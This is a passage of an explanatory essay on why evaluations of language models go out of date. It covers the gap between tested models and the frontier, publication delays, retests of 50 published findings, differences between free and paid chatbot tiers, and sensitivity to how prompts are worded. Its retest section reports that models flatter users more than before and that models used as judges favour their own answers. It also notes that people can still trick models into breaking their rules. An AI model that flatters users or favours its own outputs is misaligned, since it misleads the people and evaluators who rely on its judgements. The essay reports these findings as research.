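Testing an old model is a problem mainly when the conclusion covers more than that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. They had the DeepSeek model label every abstract, then corrected for the errors it made on papers they had labelled themselves. The estimate was 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which of the two researchers' labels they treated as correct. These general conclusions seem to be getting more common, as their share in the hand-labelled papers rose from 42% for 2022–2024 to 60% for 2025–2026.

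Some of these conclusions may be reasonable, because the audit puts a paper that tested a dozen leading models in the same category as one that tested a single old model with a short prompt, as long as both abstracts refer to AI in general. But most papers draw on a narrow range of models. Four families (OpenAI's GPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama) supply the best model in 87% of the papers whose model the audit could identify.

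The audit also counts papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, left out or neglected an important setting, and drew a conclusion about AI as a class without comparing the model with people or professionals. Among papers in fields where such a comparison is normal, 8.9% met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires only one of its two parts, the conclusion about AI as a class or the missing comparison. The invented clinical paper described at the start, which judged AI as a whole by a small old model, is therefore extreme but not rare.

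Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers reporting AI failures used older models than other papers. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, papers with negative conclusions had tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive conclusions. The margin of error ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so any tendency for negative papers to use older models must be very small.

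The lag still weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, since a newer model may succeed where an old one failed. *Frontier Lag* doesn't measure how often that would happen, because Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests.

### What publication delay adds

The 10.45-point gap is for the estimated time of the test, and it grows before the paper comes out. The first row of the table above, which assumes no delay between test and publication, gives a rough figure of 14.84 points for the gap at publication. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating the difference between the two figures as the effect of peer review, since each depends on a different assumption about dates. The gap keeps growing after publication. If the frontier continued to rise by 12.5 points a year, a paper cited two years later would be another 25 points behind.

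*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median time between a model's release and a publication's appearance online was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

| Year of publication | Publications | Median age of model | Share testing models at least a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 16% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 76% |
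| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 66% |
| 2026 | 732 | 531 days | 69% |

The median age of tested models jumped from 2023 to 2024 because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so a 2023 paper could hardly test an old chatbot. The median has changed little since then, but the oldest tenth of models were at least 996 days old in 2025 papers and at least 1,295 days old in 2026 papers. A steady median age is compatible with the growing gap in *Frontier Lag*, because an 18-month-old model is further behind when the frontier moves faster. Age also doesn't determine ability, since a small model can be new and still weak.

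Peer review seems to account for part of the delay. In 2024 the median model was 504 days old in journal articles and 226 days old in preprints, which researchers post online before review. A slow journal could account for a difference of about nine months, but the comparison covers only 42 preprints, and people who post preprints may work in faster-moving fields.

Part of the delay between testing a model and publishing the results comes before the journal receives the paper. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post by Turner (2026), describes an article that PLOS One published in April 2026. The article compared doctoral students with ChatGPT on life-science questions and concluded that the students "consistently outperform" generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner has no complaint about the study's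 design and notes that its authors acknowledge this limitation in their discussion. Review and production took only about four months, but GPT-4o was already well over a year old when the journal received the manuscript in December 2025.

Turner advises posting a preprint before peer review, which would have saved those four months. To save more time, researchers would have to rerun their tests on a current model just before submitting, which costs money and may change the results they have already written up. Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that cost and access affect which models researchers test, although they didn't measure this, and they suggest that funders should pay for access to leading models. Even a paper published quickly can soon be out of date. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to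 keep up* (2026) that someone can publish a result and see another system beat or invalidate it the following week.

Delay also makes old results harder to check, because nobody can repeat the original test once a company withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists fifteen models named in one study, ten of which were no longer available by 17 August 2026. If a newer model gives a different result, researchers can't rerun a withdrawn model in the same way to check whether the difference came from the model or from a change in the software or scoring.

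### Fifty findings tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models to see whether they still held on newer models. The findings ranged from reasoning errors to cultural bias. For each one, they used the same setup on 20 models, large and small, from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

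They then measured how much of each original effect was left. Suppose that a paper reported a certain error in 50% of answers, and that newer models make it in 10%. The relative effect, *e*, is the new figure divided by the old one:

*e* = 10% / 50% = 0.2

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. To get the new figure, Queen and Zou drew a trend line through the results of all the models in the panel, ordered by release date, and read off its value at 30 September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

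| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the findings had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. Those that expired did so after about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a news report on the study for the Russian magazine TechInsider. The shortest-lived finding was that models reason at length about simple arithmetic, which they stopped doing within about six weeks of its being described. A tendency to describe Black women in stereotyped terms as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

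These lifetimes are close to the delays in publishing. The median model in *When Technology Outruns Science* was nearly 16 months old when the paper appeared. The two periods start at different points, since Queen and Zou count from a finding's publication and the other study counts from a model's release. Still, a finding could expire before a slow journal publishes the next paper that relies on it.

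#### Fabricated citations

One outdated finding concerns invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Many people concluded that language models could not be trusted with references at all, which was sound practical advice at the time.

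Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely made up a citation, although some other models still did. Turner, who read the full case study, puts the rate for current frontier models at or near zero. Walters and Wilder therefore measured a real failure of a particular generation of models.

A finding can count as "expired" while the effect is still large enough to matter. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, a fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would have counted as expired even if one citation in nine were still invented. A researcher who used such a model without checking would soon cite a source that doesn't exist. The verdict also describes the trend line, and Queen and Zou point out that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

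Fake citations have also been accumulating in real papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that the papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's finding because the two studies measure different things. Queen and Zou tested how often recent models invent references when given a particular set of prompts, while Yin counted the fake references that ended up in papers, most of which people wrote before the newest models existed, with whatever AI products they had. The 2025 estimate equals about 0.1% of all the references Yin checked, which span more than one year, so an error that is rare in each paper can still produce a very large number of fake references across the literature.

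Both results are useful, but to different readers. Someone who wants to know whether AI *can* write a literature review with real references needs results from the best recent models. A journal editor has to deal with the manuscripts that arrive, and Yin found that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of the fake references.

#### Which failures last

The findings that no longer hold were mostly failures at tasks with a clear right answer, such as counting letters in a word, doing arithmetic in bases other than ten, and finding a fact in the middle of a long text. One example is the "strawberry" problem from the first section, which even strong models once got wrong, according to Губайловский. Models have also become much less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it.

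Seventeen findings had weakened without disappearing. One was the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. Another was trouble with two-step questions, where the model must find one fact to look up the next. Models still had some difficulty following instructions over several turns of a conversation, and still made up the names of software packages. People could still trick them into breaking their rules, though less easily than before.

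The findings that persisted or grew stronger mostly concern preferences and judgement. Three grew stronger: models used as judges favour their own answers, models give more praise to whatever the user prefers, and models' "random" numbers are not evenly spread. Three of the ten findings on models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or grew stronger, while five of the nine findings on reasoning had expired.

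A likely reason for this pattern is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer. A program can easily check whether a model counted the letters in a word correctly, but not how much praise an essay deserves. Training on people's ratings may encourage flattery, because people like praise. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions. This explanation fits the results, but Queen and Zou compared finished models and did not test what caused the changes.

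#### What the 44% can and cannot be used for

The 44% comes from 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou chose, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that any published failure has since disappeared. Even if the 50 were a random sample of all findings about language models, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 31% and 58%. Obscure failures could also last longer than famous ones, because developers know about the famous ones and have good reason to fix them, and the original prompts may have been included in the training text of later models.

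The study is also biased in the other direction, toward understating what AI can do. Its trend line combines large and small models, and it tests each model with the original setup, which may not bring out its best performance. A finding that has only "weakened" across the panel could already be false of the best model. The study measures how recent models typically perform when someone repeats an old experiment, so its results are only a lower bound.

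Some of the 50 findings concern a model's behavior rather than its ability. For example, models that still write stereotyped descriptions may be able to write better ones. The failures at counting, arithmetic and long texts come closest to showing that "AI cannot do this", and they are also the ones that disappeared most often on retesting.

### Whether a newer model's success can be assumed

People who have seen many such failures disappear may start to answer every negative result by saying the study used an old model. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter objects to this in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*. He writes that the newer model may do better, but "we cannot just assume this is the case". Anyone who claims it does needs experimental data.

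Reiter agrees that models go out of date quickly. He thinks that most papers comparing the scores of several models are of little use, because all of the models will be obsolete by the time anyone reads them. His objection is to filling the gap with optimism. His example is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Some had the help of a language model, and a control group used other sources, such as a search engine. The trial recorded how often people identified at least one condition that was relevant to the scenario:

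| Help available | Share who identified a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42–54% |
| Llama 3 | 39–50% |
| Command R+ | 34–40% |
| Search engine or other usual sources | 55–67% |

In the trial, people with a language model did worse than people without one. When the researchers gave the scenario directly to the models, the models did far better than the people using them. The models already had most of the medical knowledge they needed, but the conversations failed because people left out important details or the model did not get them to say more. A newer model, such as GPT-5.4, the latest in the GPT series when Reiter wrote, would not necessarily fix that by knowing more medicine, though it might by asking better questions.

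Reiter's point also follows from the Bayes calculation in the first section, where a failed test never raised the estimated probability that a capable system exists, however weak the setup. Showing that a study used an old model can therefore at most cancel the study's evidence against AI. Evidence that AI *can* do the task has to come from elsewhere.

Queen and Zou report that more than three-quarters of the 50 findings had expired or weakened, so anyone who repeats a well-known failure from two years ago as a fact about today's AI has a good chance of being wrong. But 28 of the findings had not expired, and 11 of those were about as strong as before or stronger. Dismissing all 50 as problems with old models would therefore have been a mistake in more than half of the cases.

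The kind of failure is a better guide than its age to whether a current model would still fail. The retests suggest that a current model will probably succeed where an older one got a sum wrong or lost a fact in a long document. The failure in the medical trial is more like those that persisted, because the trial involved several turns of conversation and a person who could unintentionally mislead the model. This is an argument by analogy, and a new trial could prove it wrong.

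The retests also suggest that a failure shared by many models may only reflect what one generation of them had in common, as with the image classifiers in the previous section. Reiter finds it "very interesting" when several models fail in the same way, even if all of them are obsolete, because this may point to a basic limit of the technology. He is right that a shared failure is more informative than a ranking of old models. But strong models as well as weak ones once had trouble counting letters, and newer models no longer do. The reversal curse has weakened but persists, and looks more like the kind of limit he has in mind.

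Reiter expects insights into how and why systems fail to outlast scores, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses the term *claim currency* for how well a conclusion still holds after the models and the products around them have changed. A finding about whether students trust AI, or how a hospital uses it, may stay informative for much longer than a ranking of models, which can go out of date with a single release. A score also stays accurate if the claim names the model, test and date. "GPT-4o scored 68% on this test in March 2025" would remain true after new models are released, but "language models score 68%" would start to go out of date at once.

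Some failures are much easier to retest than others. Queen and Zou could send old prompts to 20 models because the experiments consisted mainly of prompts and answers. Repeating the medical trial would mean recruiting people again, and Reiter reports that Bean and colleagues tried simulating the users with a language model and found that this was no substitute. Failures that arise when people use AI are therefore likely to go unchecked for longer, and often the most accurate thing to say about them is that the old models failed and nobody has yet tested the new ones.

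## Free, paid and restricted versions

Someone who wants to retry a task that an older model failed will usually open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and type in the question. Each of these products offers several models, and which one the user gets depends on whether they pay, which settings they choose and how much they have already used the product.

### What changes between tiers

A ChatGPT user's plan determines which models they can use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from early December 2026, people on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, get GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and the smallest, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Plus subscribers get a newer model, GPT-6 or its update GPT-6.2. The Pro plan adds GPT-6 Pro, which runs on another model, GPT-6 Astra. The smallest model in a family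 can be much weaker than the largest, as the GPT-5 family's FrontierMath results showed.

The plan also limits the reasoning setting. Plus subscribers can choose Medium or High but not Extra High. Free users can press a Think button, which makes Luna spend longer on the question but doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI explains that typing "think harder" into a message doesn't change the setting for Plus and Pro subscribers. A tester who didn't know this could report that extra thinking made no difference when the model hadn't done any.

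Some products choose the model or setting for the user, which engineers call *routing*. In mid-2026 ChatGPT automatically moved some questions from its fast Instant mode to its slower Thinking mode, and OpenAI let paying users turn this off. By December, ChatGPT no longer switched Plus and Pro users out of Instant for hard questions, although it could still switch for safety reasons. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported that users of Gemini's free plan have been unable to pick a model since October 2026 and that "Auto" is the only entry in their menu.

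Usage limits can change the model partway through a test. In June 2026, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker model, according to the NPR story *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI lifted the limit on free text chats in August, but paying users can still reach one. On the $200 Pro plan, anyone who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium instead, so the last questions in a long test may go to an older model than the earlier ones. Google has based Gemini's limits on computing use since May 2026, so a demanding test with complex prompts or long chats reaches the limit sooner than casual use does.

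Tiers can also differ in context length, the amount of text a model can take into account. In April 2026, Google gave free Gemini users 32,000 tokens, AI Plus subscribers 128,000 and those on higher plans a million. Google estimated that a million tokens hold about 1,500 pages, so the free allowance held about 48. A free user who uploaded a 200-page report and asked about page 150 could have got a wrong answer only because that page didn't fit. Google has changed its plans since then. When a ChatGPT chat is full, the user may be able to continue in a new one that starts from a summary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction.

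Search and other tools now differ less between tiers than the models do. Free ChatGPT can search the web and, within limits, analyse data and read uploaded files. Free Claude can search the web and run code to create files, but it lacks the Research feature for longer searches and the programming tool Claude Code.

### The offers in late 2026

The table below lists the main models in each company's plans for individuals. The sources are OpenAI's help page, Anthropic's plan table and Google's plan page, plus *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) for Google's most expensive plan.

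| Product and date | Free | Standard paid plan | Top plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 3 December | GPT-5.6 Luna | Plus: GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 | Pro: also GPT-6 Pro |
| Claude, 9 November | Sonnet, Haiku | Pro: also Opus, and Fable for an extra charge | Max and Ultra: Fable for up to half of the weekly limit |
| Gemini, 25 November | Flash-Lite | AI Pro: Gemini 4 Argon | AI Ultra: also Gemini 4 Carbon |

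Google also sells a cheaper plan, AI Plus, with a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. AI Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States. None of the three companies includes its strongest public model in the free plan.

The models available to free and paying users can change within days. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that Google began to cut free users' access to its newer models on 9 October. Four days later, Google gave paying users a stronger model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

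Even the companies' own pages give conflicting information about their models. An entry for 7 October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, but both OpenAI help pages from December list GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have delayed or reversed the change, or failed to update a page. Google's plan page advertises Gemini 4 Argon at the top but further down still describes the older 3.1 Pro as "our leading model". Press guides also go out of date. On 13 August, TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) named GPT-5.5 Instant as the free model, although OpenAI was already replacing it with Luna.

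### Finding out which model answered

"I asked ChatGPT" could therefore mean that a small free model answered immediately, or that GPT-6 Pro ran several agents in parallel on parts of the problem, as it has been able to do since October. The date narrows this down only partly. Free ChatGPT alone ran on at least three models in 2026: a version of GPT-5.2 in March, GPT-5.5 by the summer and Luna from August.

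Even a model's full name may not identify the version that was used. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, but only in ChatGPT's Chat section. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and its product for longer tasks, Work, kept a different version under the same name. A failure by "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Chat is therefore weak evidence of how the Codex version would do on a programming task.

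The simplest precaution is to write down the plan, the date, the label in the model menu and the thinking level before asking anything. The tester should also look up the label, because it may not name the exact model. In ChatGPT's menu, for example, "GPT-6" stands for GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels but for GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level, and "Latest" will refer to a different model after the next update. A usage-limit notice during the test may mean that the model has changed. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how to look up which model gave an earlier answer, so notes made at the time are useful. Asking the chatbot to name its model is unreliable, because the answer can come only from its training or from hidden instructions, and either may be wrong or missing.

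Testers who need to be certain which model they are using can use the company's *API*, which lets a program send requests to a model the tester names. The API also gives access to strong models without a monthly plan. Anthropic sells Fable through its API at standard rates, and Google does the same with Gemini 4 Carbon. Keverenge gives Carbon's prices from 1 December as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A question with 10,000 tokens of each would cost about 24 cents, so cost is seldom a good reason to judge AI by a free model on short tasks.

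### One comparison of free and paid answers

The most detailed comparison of ChatGPT's tiers, *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026), examines the style of the answers. On 5 March 2026, Scherr used the API to put health questions to three OpenAI models on 11 topics, including diabetes, fitness and mental health. Each topic had a neutral question and a version that also mentioned something a social media influencer had done. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving 1,320 answers in total.

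Software then measured length, readability and tone. The readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, is higher for easier text, and US health authorities recommend that patient materials score about 60 to 80. The tone score runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Model | Access in March 2026 | Average words | Readability | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free until 13 February | 227 | 26.7 | 0.88 |
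| GPT-5.2-chat | Free | 305 | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid | 423 | 42.8 | 0.46 |

Scherr presents this as a paradox in which the better models wrote longer and more readable answers that were also colder. The largest differences are between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-thinking, but GPT-4o was an older model that OpenAI had removed from the free tier about three weeks before the test, so this is not really a comparison of free with paid. The two current models' answers were almost equally readable. The paid one's were about 39% longer and had a less positive tone, which may be appropriate when the subject is an illness.

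All three averages are far below the recommended range. Scherr also says that none of the 1,320 answers reached it, but that can't be quite right, because the highest score in the paper is 70.21.

The audit also found more signs of bias in the paid model's answers, but this result deserves little weight. A small language model assigned the scores, and its scores for religious bias correlated strongly (0.86) with its scores for bias in length, although these should be very different things. Scherr cautions that the scores don't confirm actual bias. Differences between the models accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in the scores.

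By Scherr's estimates, mentioning an influencer in the prompt made answers about 17 words longer on average and lowered readability by nearly 4 points. GPT-5.2-thinking added about 51 words and GPT-5.2-chat about 27, while GPT-4o wrote about 26 fewer. The mention affected readability more than paying did, when comparing the two current models. That comparison is rough, because answers on the same topic are so similar that the 1,320 readability scores carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. Some of the extra length may also be reasonable, since the mention of an influencer gave the model one more thing to respond to.

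Scherr's audit shows that two people who ask "ChatGPT" about the same illness on the same day can get noticeably different answers. It can't show whether the free model fails at tasks that the paid one can do, because Scherr didn't check whether the answers were correct. The results also may not match what users see, because Scherr used the API, and OpenAI probably applies other settings in the app.

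### Models that outsiders cannot test

Even the most expensive subscription doesn't include every existing model. When Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, it gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. AI Ultra subscribers, businesses and paying developers got it from 10 November, as Keverenge reports. For about two weeks, an ordinary tester could not test Google's most capable model.

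In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

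On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A short web summary, *Claude Fable 5 Free Through June 22*, describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted. If a task set off the safeguards, a tester could have seen the weaker model fail and blamed Fable 5. (A later section covers models that refuse a task outright.)

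Companies also have internal models that no outsider can use. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. The Record described the papers in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Two days later Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4.

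Nobody has shown that public models would have failed at these problems. The DeepMind agents also had an expert guiding them, which may have mattered as much as the model. But anyone who had tested only public models on such problems in November and seen them all fail would have been wrong to conclude that no existing AI could solve them. Outsiders can search for the best result in the first section's inequality only among models they can use.

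For most purposes a claim about public models is enough, since a company choosing software can't buy an internal model. But the claim may not hold for long. Carbon went from selected users to paying customers in about two weeks, and the public got a model of the Mythos class about two months after Anthropic restricted the first one. Someone who wants to know whether AI could already threaten a security system also has to consider unreleased models, which outsiders can learn about only from the companies or the few people with access.

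### What most people use

Most people use much weaker models than these. About 3% of US households paid for AI in February 2026, according to the Bank of America Institute in the NPR story. The institute studies payments by the bank's customers, so its figure leaves out subscriptions that employers and universities pay for. The number of paying households had grown by about 10% in a year. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), says at least 90% of its users don't pay.

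A bare report that "ChatGPT failed" therefore probably refers to a free model. Suppose that nine in ten such reports come from free users, and that the free model fails 60% of the tasks that some AI can do while the best paid model fails 10%, like the weak and strong setups in the first section. When the plan isn't mentioned, the chance of failure on such a task is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. A report of failure that doesn't mention the plan then lowers a 50% estimate that some AI can do the task to about 35%. A report that named the best paid model would lower it to about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a report with no plan or model should count for little more than a free-tier failure.

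People who have only used free versions may well underrate current AI, but there is little direct evidence that they do. OpenAI has described a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans thinks the phrase lets OpenAI avoid admitting that many people have found little use for the product. The phrase describes how people use AI, which may have little to do with what they believe about it. Paying users could also misjudge the difference between free and paid versions. One ChatGPT subscriber in the NPR story, who had never tried the free version, asked ChatGPT whether the subscription was worth keeping, and it recommended keeping it. A proper study would ask free and paying users whether AI can do certain tasks and compare their answers with tests of the best models.

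Free plans can also include leading models. In mid-2026 every ChatGPT tier included GPT-5.5, then a current model, although free users soon hit the usage limit. Around September, Google still gave free Gemini users some access to 3.1 Pro, its advanced model at the time. Evans expects advertising to help OpenAI fund free access to its most powerful models. A failure on a free plan can therefore be fairly strong evidence if the tester can show that a leading model gave the answer.

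For some questions, the free version is the right one to test. A health agency that wants to know what advice the public gets from chatbots would learn little from testing GPT-6 Pro, which few people use. Scherr points out that older people and people with low incomes are among those most likely to depend on free versions, and they may also be harmed most by a bad answer. A test of the free version should use the app with its default settings, including any automatic routing, because that is what the public uses. A finding that free ChatGPT gave unsafe advice in December 2026 could be true and important even if the best model available that month would have answered every question correctly.

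## Prompts and reasoning settings

A tester who knows which model is answering still has to decide how to word the question and, in many products, how long the model should reason. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the output depends on all the text the model receives.

A prompt specifies the task. Someone who pastes in an essay and writes "look at this" could want a summary, a grade or corrections. The prompt also supplies information, such as a table needed to answer a question, and sets the form of the answer, which matters when a program marks it. It can also get the model to write out intermediate steps. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes down a partial result can use it later, while one that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation before its first word.

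Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, showed how much written steps can matter when they asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in short ranges, such as 3904 to 3912. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The weaker prompt asked only for the count. The better prompt also told the model to think step by step, but gave no definition, hint or worked example.

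| Version of GPT-4 | Correct without the instruction | Correct with "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

With the instruction, the March version checked the numbers from 3904 to 3912 one at a time and correctly found two happy numbers, 3907 and 3910.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions to find out whether GPT-4 had changed. With the step-by-step prompt, the score on happy numbers fell by 48 points in three months. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was deteriorating, and the results seemed to confirm this.

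The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper had not shown a loss of capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities mainly from its first, very expensive round of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it changes how the model responds to a given prompt.

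Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the paper's first version tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

That conclusion was a little too strong. Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this balanced version. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out non-primes with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of the non-primes in that range have a factor below 30. The March version could evidently recognise many of these easier cases.

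The June version of GPT-4 usually did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its answers to the prime question averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Without the instruction, the gap between the versions was only about 9 points on primes, and the June version did slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to that instruction.

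The paper's programming test supports Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, so GPT-4 had become better at writing correct code. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. That explanation is plausible but unproven for the prime number test, since their post includes no prompt that restores the March score.

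Users still had a problem. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that an application can start malfunctioning when its underlying model changes without notice. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a frustrated user gets little comfort from hearing that the model still has the capability.

### Wording and format

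*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several early studies that found trivial changes to a prompt could have very large effects. One found gaps of up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. In another, the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, an early Meta model, were 45 points apart.

Some of this sensitivity came from scoring that marked correct answers as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, the score of Google's small Gemma-2 model on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another model read the written answers and judged whether they were right, Gemma-2 averaged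 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point across templates.

A steady average can hide questions that a model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another. Human markers checked a sample of the answers from Hua and colleagues' study and found that 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" on the same set, running each question 100 times. Each phrase beat the other by up to 60 points on some questions when they tested GPT-4o, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

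There may therefore be no best wording. In Sadrieh's own tests of four models, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how well a particular wording suited a particular example. A tester who asks one question in one way learns little about how the model handles that kind of question. Repeating the same prompt won't necessarily reveal the problem, either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most relevant genes from a data set. Some models gave nearly the same list each time the wording was repeated, but a very different list when it was changed.

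The evidence on whether newer models are less sensitive to wording is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 open models and found that larger and fine-tuned ones were less sensitive. But it measured changes in how each model internally combines the words of a question, and these often occur even when the answer stays the same. Tests of accuracy on recent models are small. In *Magenta* (2026), rewording the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics exam lowered a large model's score by 3.3 points and a small model's by 10, which is a difference of one problem and three problems. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories of a user, reworded 50 cases. Failure rates changed by at most 8 points in the examples it gives, so those failures probably did not depend on the exact wording.

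Difficult tasks can still reveal weaknesses in a recent model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the study of ordering problems from the first section, also presented each problem in an equivalent form. It found that GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting did almost equally well on both forms up to a certain problem size. On the largest problems, the model solved 94% of the originals but only 65% of the equivalents.

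### Worked examples

A prompt can include a few solved examples before the real question. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they can show what counts as an answer, how long it should be and which labels to use, all of which are hard to describe briefly. Lampinen's examples of nested sentences, described in the first section, gave the models some of the preparation the human participants had received.

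Examples also make a model less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, according to Qin and colleagues. However, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a study in which changing only the order of the examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. Models that can take in hundreds of examples depend much less on the order. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how models handle individual characters, runs every task with no examples, one example and four, so readers can see whether a model that fails without examples still fails with them.

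### Instructions to reason step by step

Around 2022, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt could greatly improve a model's answers, and the technique became known as *chain-of-thought prompting*. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 data sets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the instruction made almost no difference unless the question or answer contained an equals sign.

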